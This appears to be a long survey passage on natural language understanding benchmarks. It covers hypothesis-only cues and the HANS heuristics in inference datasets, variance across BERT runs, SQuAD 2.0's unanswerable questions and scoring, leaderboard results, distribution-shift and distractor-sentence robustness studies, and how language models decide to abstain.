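In SNLI, words like "sleeping" and "cat" in a hypothesis suggest contradiction. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and annotators probably wrote "cat" to contradict the many pictures of dogs. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of the word cues, since their example of an entailed hypothesis for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". But even the most common of the five words that best indicate contradiction in MNLI appears in only 7.6% of contradictions. Length is also a cue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones.

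Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy pairs, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three strong models they retrained, scored 77.0 on matched MNLI overall, 87.6 on the easy pairs and 64.1 on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But 64.1 is far above chance, so DIIN must have gained some information by comparing the sentences.

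A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset's hypotheses contain cues to the label, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on full pairs uses those cues. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all trained on full MNLI pairs, fell to about 35.5% when the premise was missing at test time. It treats this as a sign that the models ignore the cues. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models had never seen an input without a premise and may have given nearly every input the same label.

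The problem affects many inference datasets, but not all. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a parallel study by Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a similar classifier on two of GLUE's tasks. It scored 54.3% on MNLI but 47.7% on RTE, which is below chance for two labels.

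Replacing the workers with language models makes the cues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 86% to 96% right on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of 133,629 pairs, because swimming is incompatible with most things people do in photographs.

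Developers now check new datasets with the hypothesis-only test. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports hypothesis-only accuracy of 41% to 42% on its new Hebrew inference set and 47% to 58% on an older one, compared with 33% by chance.

### HANS and the word-overlap heuristics

Another kind of shortcut uses both sentences but ignores most of their grammar. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so a model could learn that a hypothesis made only of the premise's words is usually entailed. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) named three versions of this heuristic and built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect them.

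| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of the premise's words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" |
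| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" and "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" |

These heuristics work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it, so a model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs gets 89% of them right. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

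HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that any noun can sensibly do or undergo any action, which means a model can't reject a hypothesis because it sounds absurd. They also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the test needs. HANS has only two labels, so they counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

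McCoy et al. trained four models on MNLI. BERT scored 84.1%, two models that align the sentences word by word scored 77.3% and 72.4%, and a model that builds on each sentence's grammatical tree scored 67.0%. On HANS, all four were nearly perfect on the entailed pairs. On the non-entailed pairs, where chance is 50%, most of their scores were below 10%. BERT did best overall, with 39% on one type of lexical-overlap pair, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

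Some of the HANS sentences are hard for people too. Workers on Mechanical Turk got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they evidently weren't using the heuristics.

BERT may be able to represent who did what to whom despite this failure. Other work had found that it does well at matching verbs with their subjects, and McCoy and colleagues think that MNLI never made this information useful for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, none of which appear in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4%).

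Some of BERT's improvement from the added training data came from learning its templates. When some templates were left out, BERT handled certain sentence types it hadn't been trained on but got 0% on entailed passives, probably because it had learned from the non-entailed passives to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive.

### One hundred runs of the same model

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the random order of the training examples.

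| Test, accuracy in % | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| All non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 1 | 4 |

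The copies of BERT were nearly interchangeable on MNLI. All 100 were right on 66% of the development pairs, and all 100 were wrong on another 5%. On the swapped pairs, some copies always followed the heuristic and others got two thirds right. Every copy failed on passives. The failure on passives comes from the combination of BERT and MNLI, while the result for swapped pairs depends largely on chance.

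*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that did well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which gives the model's training error for each setting of its weights. Every path between the two groups passes through higher error.

These results weaken any ranking that gives each system one score from a single run. A team that picked the best of the 100 copies by MNLI score would learn almost nothing about how that copy handles word order. Two models with equal scores may have learned quite different rules.

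Reporting a HANS score as well doesn't solve this if each model is run only once. Scores on swapped pairs have a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 × √2 = 24 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same model will differ by 40 points or more about one time in ten. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 8 points.

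Ordinary GLUE scores vary between runs as well. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, GLUE's paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Choosing seeds by validation score didn't help much for BERT-base, since the top 15% of runs beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

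### Larger models and better training

Methods for discouraging shortcuts have raised BERT's HANS scores without solving the problem. Some use a "product of experts", which pairs the model during training with a second model that uses only the shortcut, so the main model gains little from learning it too. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), this raised BERT-base from 59.0% to 69.8% on HANS when the researchers specified the shortcut in advance. A method that finds shortcuts automatically reached 62.3%.

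*UNMASK* (2026) also searches for shortcuts automatically. It raised BERT-base from 9.5% to 54.3% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs and lowered its MNLI score by about one point. But results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three seeds.

Using a larger model helps more. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any examples, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned BERT-base. Size alone doesn't explain this, however. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on 128 MNLI examples, and none averaged above 62% on HANS, though the models may not have learned the task fully from so few examples. The small Gemma 3 1B model scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms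 in Language Models* (2026).

A higher HANS score can also come from a new bias. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's input, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model predicted entailment less often. That helps on HANS, where models often wrongly predict entailment because the sentences share words.

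Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether doing well on one hard test predicts doing well on another. During each training run they measured accuracy on several test sets, subtracted the accuracy predicted from the training task, and correlated what remained. They found no consistent pattern, and two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. So HANS is useful for finding three particular shortcuts, but a good score on it doesn't show that a model is free of others.

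### Current models and unseen sentences

In their November 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the inputs of eight large language models and measured how much of their performance survived. If s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, the share that a model retains is

R = 100 · (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

On a three-label task, where guessing gets 33.3% accuracy, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 100 × (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) ≈ 65% of its advantage over guessing. They compared MNLI with ANLI (Adversarial NLI), whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Some of the results follow.

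| System | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Without nouns, a human reader would often not know what the sentences are about. Models that answer directly still kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the one exception, though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

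RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model from 2019, beats GPT-4o and Grok 4.7 on MNLI but loses to both by more than 15 points on ANLI. It has learned how MNLI's workers used the labels, while the newer models were given only an instruction. Some of the newer models' errors on MNLI may not be errors. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong and found that all of them could be read in more than one way.

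Models might also do well on damaged MNLI sentences because they memorised the originals. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known cues, and volunteers checked the labels.

When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their advantage on the cue-free pairs. Memory can't explain either result, so current models use cues when a dataset contains them.

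But the same models scored 93% to 98% on the undamaged cue-free pairs, so they can draw simple inferences without the cues. These figures are approximate because most pairs had only one human annotator and the set is easier than MNLI, but they are the best evidence here that a model can use a shortcut and still be able to draw inferences without it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", which they regard as a matter of degree.

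### What a test of understanding would need

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that the standard benchmarks are broken and propose four requirements for better ones. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The labels should be reliable. The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter, and it shouldn't reward harmful social biases.

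MNLI fails the first requirement because a system can gain points by learning the cues. Its labels are doubtful too. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. On such examples, a model can beat individual people by learning which label the majority tends to choose.

Many researchers responded to these problems by collecting examples that current models get wrong, as in ANLI. Bowman and Dahl oppose this as a general solution. Such a test leaves out skills the reference model already has, so a new model can lack them without scoring lower. A new model can also rise in the ranking just by making different mistakes from the reference model. This criticism applies less to HANS, because its templates come from a hypothesis about three heuristics rather than a search for BERT's errors.

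They would keep ordinary test sets but improve how people write the examples, for instance by paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words. They admit this would be expensive, estimating that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

Bowman and Dahl limit their goal to understanding ordinary text within a specific task, language variety and subject area. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) examines what "general" means in GLUE's name. He sorts uses of language by how much the participants interact and how much background they share, from two friends cooking together to an encyclopedia article written for strangers. He argues that large benchmarks test almost only the second kind, though people learn language through the first. Even a version of MNLI without cues that models can use as shortcuts would have this gap.

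In conversation, people also keep track of what the other person knows, ask for clarification and use facts they have just learned. A system that labels isolated sentence pairs needs none of these abilities. Schlangen therefore wants anyone who claims to measure general understanding to say what they think it consists of.

He also sets a condition for understanding that no test score could meet. People who rely on someone's answer expect them to give reasons and take responsibility if the reasons are bad, and he doubts that this commitment can exist without a human behind it. He therefore thinks that language models may be able to model understanding but can't understand. That conclusion depends on treating responsibility as part of understanding, which many people would dispute. His point about coverage doesn't depend on it, and applies to any score built only from short written texts.

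## SQuAD 2.0: questions with and without an answer in the text

Natural language inference compares two sentences, whereas reading comprehension requires a system to answer a question about a whole paragraph. The best-known reading comprehension dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced and GLUE reused for its QNLI task.

SQuAD has 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers read one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the shortest span, or unbroken run of words, that answered each one. The website showed a reminder to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, since a question that repeats the paragraph's wording is easy to match to the right sentence. In a paragraph about rain and snow, for example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is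 "gravity".

An average SQuAD paragraph has 137 words, so it has 137 × 138 / 2 = 9,453 possible answer spans. Stanford's course handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021) describes the usual way to choose one. For each word, the model estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It then picks the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product. If "gravity" has a start probability of 0.8 and an end probability of 0.9, that one-word span scores 0.72.

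### Why version 2.0 added unanswerable questions

In SQuAD 1.1, every question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model only has to pick the span that fits best and never has to check that the span answers the question. If a question asks for a year and the paragraph mentions only one, the model can pick it without using the rest of the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) attributed two known problems to this. Other researchers had found that models could do well by matching the answer type and the surrounding words, and Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph could mislead models.

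SQuAD 2.0 keeps the original SQuAD questions and adds 53,775 new ones, written by paid workers, that the paragraphs don't answer. Each new question had to be about the paragraph's topic, because otherwise a model could spot it by how few words it shared with the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as a company name if the question asked for a company. Workers saw the existing questions for each paragraph, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

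One paragraph, from the article on the US Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and says these later laws met "little opposition". A worker wrote the unanswerable question "Which laws faced significant opposition?", with "later laws" as the plausible wrong answer. Another question was "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but a model that picks a name near a date may answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". About half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that workers had marked.

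Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set by type.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | The text gives a forecast from a third report, and the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction made them decline | 20% |
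| Something the text rules out | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave everyone free | 15% |
| Negation added or removed | Pharmacies outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | Troops retreated to a city and held it, and the question asks when they left for good | 4% |
| Other questions the text leaves open | Scientists identified the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
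| Answerable after all | | 7% |

The last row counts questions wrongly labeled unanswerable. If the same share holds for the test set, where 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are labeled unanswerable, about 300 of those labels are wrong. A perfect reader who answered all 300 would lose 3.4 points. The share comes from a sample of only 100, so the true value could be between roughly 3% and 14%, and the loss could be half or twice as large.

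Writing the unanswerable questions by hand made them harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the same models on unanswerable questions that they generated automatically, either by pairing a question with another paragraph of the same article or by swapping words according to rules. The best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 on these two sets, compared with 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development set.

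### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to one of the workers' answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the worker's answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

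Rajpurkar and colleagues give an example in which one person marked "movement of the monsoon trough" and another "monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the official answer and a system gives the shorter one. Scoring ignores "the", so the official answer has four words and the system's has two, both correct. Exact match is 0. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Development and test questions have at least three official answers, and the system gets its best score against any of them. If another worker had marked "the monsoon trough", the system would score 1 on both exact match and F1.

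F1 ignores word order and treats all words alike, so a wrong answer can get a high score. One SQuAD question asks why the inventor Nikola Tesla was returned to the town of Gospic, and the answer is "not having a residence permit". The answer "having a residence permit" means the opposite but would still get an F1 of 0.86.

Exact match can also mark correct answers from language models as wrong, since these models write their own replies instead of selecting a span. *SAGE-QA* (2026) gives an example about the travelling salesman problem, in which a model's answer is correct and supported by the passage but scores zero because its wording differs from the official answer.

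### Deciding when to abstain

On an unanswerable question, a system scores 1 on both measures if it gives no answer and 0 if it gives any answer. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when this probability exceeded a threshold. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set.

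The scoring rule determines what a good threshold is. Let p be the probability that there is no answer, and f the F1 that the model's best span would get on average if there is one. Answering earns (1 − p) × f on average, and abstaining earns p. Abstaining is therefore better when

p > f / (1 + f)

The threshold is 0.47 for a model whose spans usually score 0.9, and 0.33 for one whose spans usually score 0.5. A weaker answer adds less to the expected score, so the model should abstain at a lower probability that the question has no answer.

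This assumes that the probabilities are accurate, but SQuAD 2.0's training data would bias them. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions. If the two sets differ only in this proportion, a one-third chance of no answer, estimated by a model that learned its probabilities from the training data, should be about one half for a test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues suspect that this is why tuning the threshold did slightly better than taking the model's most probable prediction.

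A system that always abstains is right only on the unanswerable questions, so it scores 4,332 / 8,862 = 48.9%, a natural baseline for SQuAD 2.0. In 2018, the best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3, which was 17 points above this baseline and 23 points below the human score of 89.5. The same kind of model had scored 85.8 when trained and tested on SQuAD 1.1, only 5.4 points below people.

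The overall score also combines two abilities, finding the right span and recognizing when there is none. A system that abstains on 95% of the unanswerable questions and has an average F1 of 56 on the others would score about 75, as would a system that abstains on only 60% but has an average F1 of 89 on the others. A law firm that wants to avoid invented answers would prefer the first system, while a search engine that shows the source text next to the answer might prefer the second.

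*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) separates deciding whether a question can be answered from extracting the answer, for 13 language models on a different dataset. Adding worked examples with answers to the prompt raised the average token F1 from 0.692 to 0.706, and 64% of this gain came from changes in whether the models answered rather than from finding better spans. Adding an example of an unanswerable question reduced wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 14.3%, but increased the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 10.5% to 14.2%.

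### The leaderboard

Stanford has never released the SQuAD test set. Teams upload their whole model, and Stanford runs it on the hidden questions, whereas GLUE collects only predictions. An archived copy of the leaderboard from 20 May 2024 lists these results, among others.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| September 2018 | nlnet | 74.3 | 77.1 |
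| November 2018 | BERT | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| March 2019 | BERT with additions (ensemble) | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble) | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| April 2020 | SA-Net on ALBERT (ensemble) | 90.7 | 93.0 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| People | | 86.8 | 89.5 |

The March 2019 entry was the first to beat the human score on both measures, by 0.02 points of F1. Systems closed a 23-point gap in under ten months, then gained 3.7 points in the next two years. IE-Net's lead in exact match over the April 2020 entry comes from 19 questions, and its lead over the second-placed system from six. (Whether gaps this small mean anything is a question for significance tests and for item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is.)

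The newest entry in the archived copy of the leaderboard dates from September 2023. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes public code, listed the last change to the leaderboard's repository as 13 October 2023. In November 2026, *SAGE-QA* still used IE-Net as its leaderboard reference point, so the top of the leaderboard has probably not changed.

The 14 highest entries are all ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models. The best single model has an F1 of 92.5. Among methods entered both as a single model and as an ensemble, the ensemble scores about 1.3 points higher. ALBERT, for example, scores 90.9 alone and 92.2 as an ensemble. Training choices also affect the score. In July 2019, a team from Facebook and the University of Washington submitted an "original" BERT that scored 83.3 and a "tuned" one of the same size that scored 85.9.

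SQuAD 2.0 ranks whole systems, so its scores are only indirect evidence about sentence representations. The leading models are cross-encoders fine-tuned on SQuAD's questions, and they label positions in a paragraph rather than producing sentence vectors. A better score can come from a better pretrained encoder, but also from an ensemble, a better threshold or an extra module that checks the answer. Comparing BERT with the systems just before it suggests that pretrained representations helped a great deal, but comparing the top ten entries gives almost no information about representations.

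The human score of 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0 is not a firm upper limit. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers to spend about a minute on each question, collected 4.8 answers per question on average and took the majority vote, so the score measures a group's combined answers rather than one person's. The earlier procedure, used for SQuAD 1.1, treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the others' as correct. It produced a human score of 86.8 on the original release, and the version 1.1 leaderboard lists 91.2. Many of the errors were disagreements about how much of a phrase to highlight, so a person who knows the dataset's style can score higher.

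### New test sets for SQuAD 1.1

For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the official ones, and then answered about 1,000 questions from the SQuAD 1.1 development set. Their average F1 was 95.1, as high as the best model's.

Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether years of competition had spoiled the test set. Teams see one another's scores and copy what works, so models may gradually come to fit this particular set of questions even though the questions are hidden. The researchers followed the original procedure to make four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and ran more than 100 leaderboard models on them.

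They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on a new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D is the model's expected error on fresh questions from the same source as the old test set, and L_D′ is its expected error on fresh questions from the new source. The first part is the effect of overfitting to the old test set, the second is the effect of changing the source, and the third is chance variation in which questions are in the new set, which is small with thousands of questions. The new Wikipedia set comes from nearly the same source as the old test set, so a large drop would point to overfitting.

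| F1 | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting to the old test set. Scores on the new Wikipedia set fell by 1.5 points on average, and the order of the models hardly changed. The best models lost somewhat more than the weakest, as they would with overfitting. But human scores also fell, by 2.7 points, and people can't have overfitted, so the new questions are probably a little harder or noisier.

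The hidden test set also helped identify three models that had trained on the development set, whose answers are public. They were the only models whose development and test scores did not match closely.

Changing the source of the text hurt models much more than people. Models lost 3.8 points on average on the *New York Times* set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had harder types of answer, more complicated grammar or more need for outside knowledge, but none of these explained the drops.

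Models that scored higher on SQuAD still generally scored higher on the other sources. On the Amazon set, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 more points. But the relationship is loose enough to mislead someone choosing between two good models. XLNet and XLNet-123 are 0.2 points apart on SQuAD, but XLNet-123 scores 4 points higher on Amazon reviews. On the *New York Times* set, XLNet lost almost 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores.

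Training on more varied data helped only some models. Miller and colleagues also tested entries from a 2019 contest whose organisers provided six question-answering datasets for training. One entry, Delphi, beat every model trained only on SQuAD on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many others did no better than expected from their SQuAD scores, and all the entries scored well below people.

### Attacks on models trained on SQuAD 2.0

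Training on unanswerable questions should make a model harder to fool if it teaches the model to check its answers. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a BERT variant that learns to predict hidden spans) on SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added to each paragraph a sentence that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. For example, one question asks for the body of water to the east (the Colorado River), and the added sentence names one to the west.

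| F1 on answerable questions | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on 2.0, forced to answer | 91.4 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT, trained on 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 |
| SpanBERT, trained on 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 |
| SpanBERT, trained on 2.0, forced to answer | 91.3 | 75.8 |

Many of the new errors that make the models look worse after training on SQuAD 2.0 were abstentions. RoBERTa switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions, and its second choice was often good. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models trained on 2.0 withstood the attack 5 to 7 points better than those trained on 1.1. They also did better under attack on four of five other question-answering datasets. The comparison somewhat favors the models trained on 2.0, because a system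 can only be forced to answer if somebody already knows that every question has an answer.

Their second attack targets abstention by adding a sentence to the paragraph that repeats most of the question's wording but puts "not" before an adjective. In one example, the question asks which choice authors typically leave independent, and the paragraph's answer is "encoding". The added sentence mentions another choice that is typically "left not independent". The attack lowered the F1 of the three models trained on 2.0 from 78–87 to 21–29. Most of the drop came from abstentions, as the models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all the questions.

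Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether there is an answer. This would resemble the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposed in inference models, and it fits the shifts towards "unanswerable". But Tran and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly or check how people cope with the added sentences, some of which are barely grammatical. Poor wording is still unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

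### Whether other benchmarks rank methods the same way

These results show that a system trained on SQuAD often does badly elsewhere. A researcher who uses the leaderboard to choose a method instead needs to know whether that method would still be better than the others after training on other data. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* They trained and tested 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They call the agreement between two benchmarks' rankings concurrence.

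One of their measures is Kendall's τ, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs of approaches are in the same order on both benchmarks and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.92 means that about 8 pairs change order, and a τ of 0.77 means that about 22 do. Liu and colleagues treat τ values above 0.8 as high.

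| Benchmark | How it differs from SQuAD 1.1 | τ with SQuAD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Very short passages | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Answers combine several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | Workers wrote questions from summaries of news articles | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | Real search queries | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions need arithmetic or counting | 0.77 |

This is good evidence that SQuAD is useful for comparing methods. Developers had tested all 20 approaches on SQuAD first, and their improvements mostly carried over to quite different questions. Even with 20,000 training questions instead of 88,000, SQuAD ranked the approaches almost identically (0.94). As in the comparison of STS with passage retrieval, part of the agreement must come from the wide range of approaches. This is less of a worry because Liu and colleagues report that concurrence is also high when the pretrained models and the older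 ones are taken separately. However, they used SQuAD 1.1, so the result doesn't cover abstention.

Concurrence doesn't show that the benchmarks measure understanding. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from a database of facts. Its passages are lists of fragments such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", yet it ranked the approaches much as SQuAD does. Another benchmark used passages of random words, where the task is to find the place whose words resemble those of the question. Its ranking agreed closely with SQuAD's for models without pretraining but not for pretrained ones. So among models without pretraining, skill at fuzzy word matching alone can produce a ranking like SQuAD's. Not every benchmark agrees with SQuAD, though. One called bAbI, which uses artificial stories, ranked the approaches very differently, and most models scored either nearly 100% or close to chance on it.

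### Abstention in current language models

Researchers now use SQuAD 2.0 mostly to test whether a language model declines to answer when it should. It is one of 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* (2025), whose subtitle reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the other datasets as including questions with false premises, several possible readings or answers nobody knows. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites *AbstentionBench*'s finding that extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

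Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They used 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 and two other datasets. Before a model writes anything, it has a score for every possible first word. They subtracted the best score among words that begin a refusal, such as "Unsure", from the best score among all other words:

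Δ = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well Δ separates the two kinds of question, using the probability that a random answerable question has a higher Δ than a random unanswerable one, which would be 0.5 by chance. It averaged 0.81 over all models and datasets, and was lowest, at 0.64, for the smallest Llama model on SQuAD 2.0. That seems plausible, since workers wrote that dataset's unanswerable questions to look answerable. A small classifier trained on the relevant parts of the network made the right choice 12.2 points more often than the models did on their own, so the models evidently contained information about answerability that they didn't fully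 use.

A classifier that works on a model's frozen activations gives more direct evidence about sentence representations than a place on the SQuAD leaderboard. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) similarly uses a single direction in a model's internal vectors to detect whether a question is answerable. The method works well when the researchers find and test the direction on the same dataset. They used four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0.

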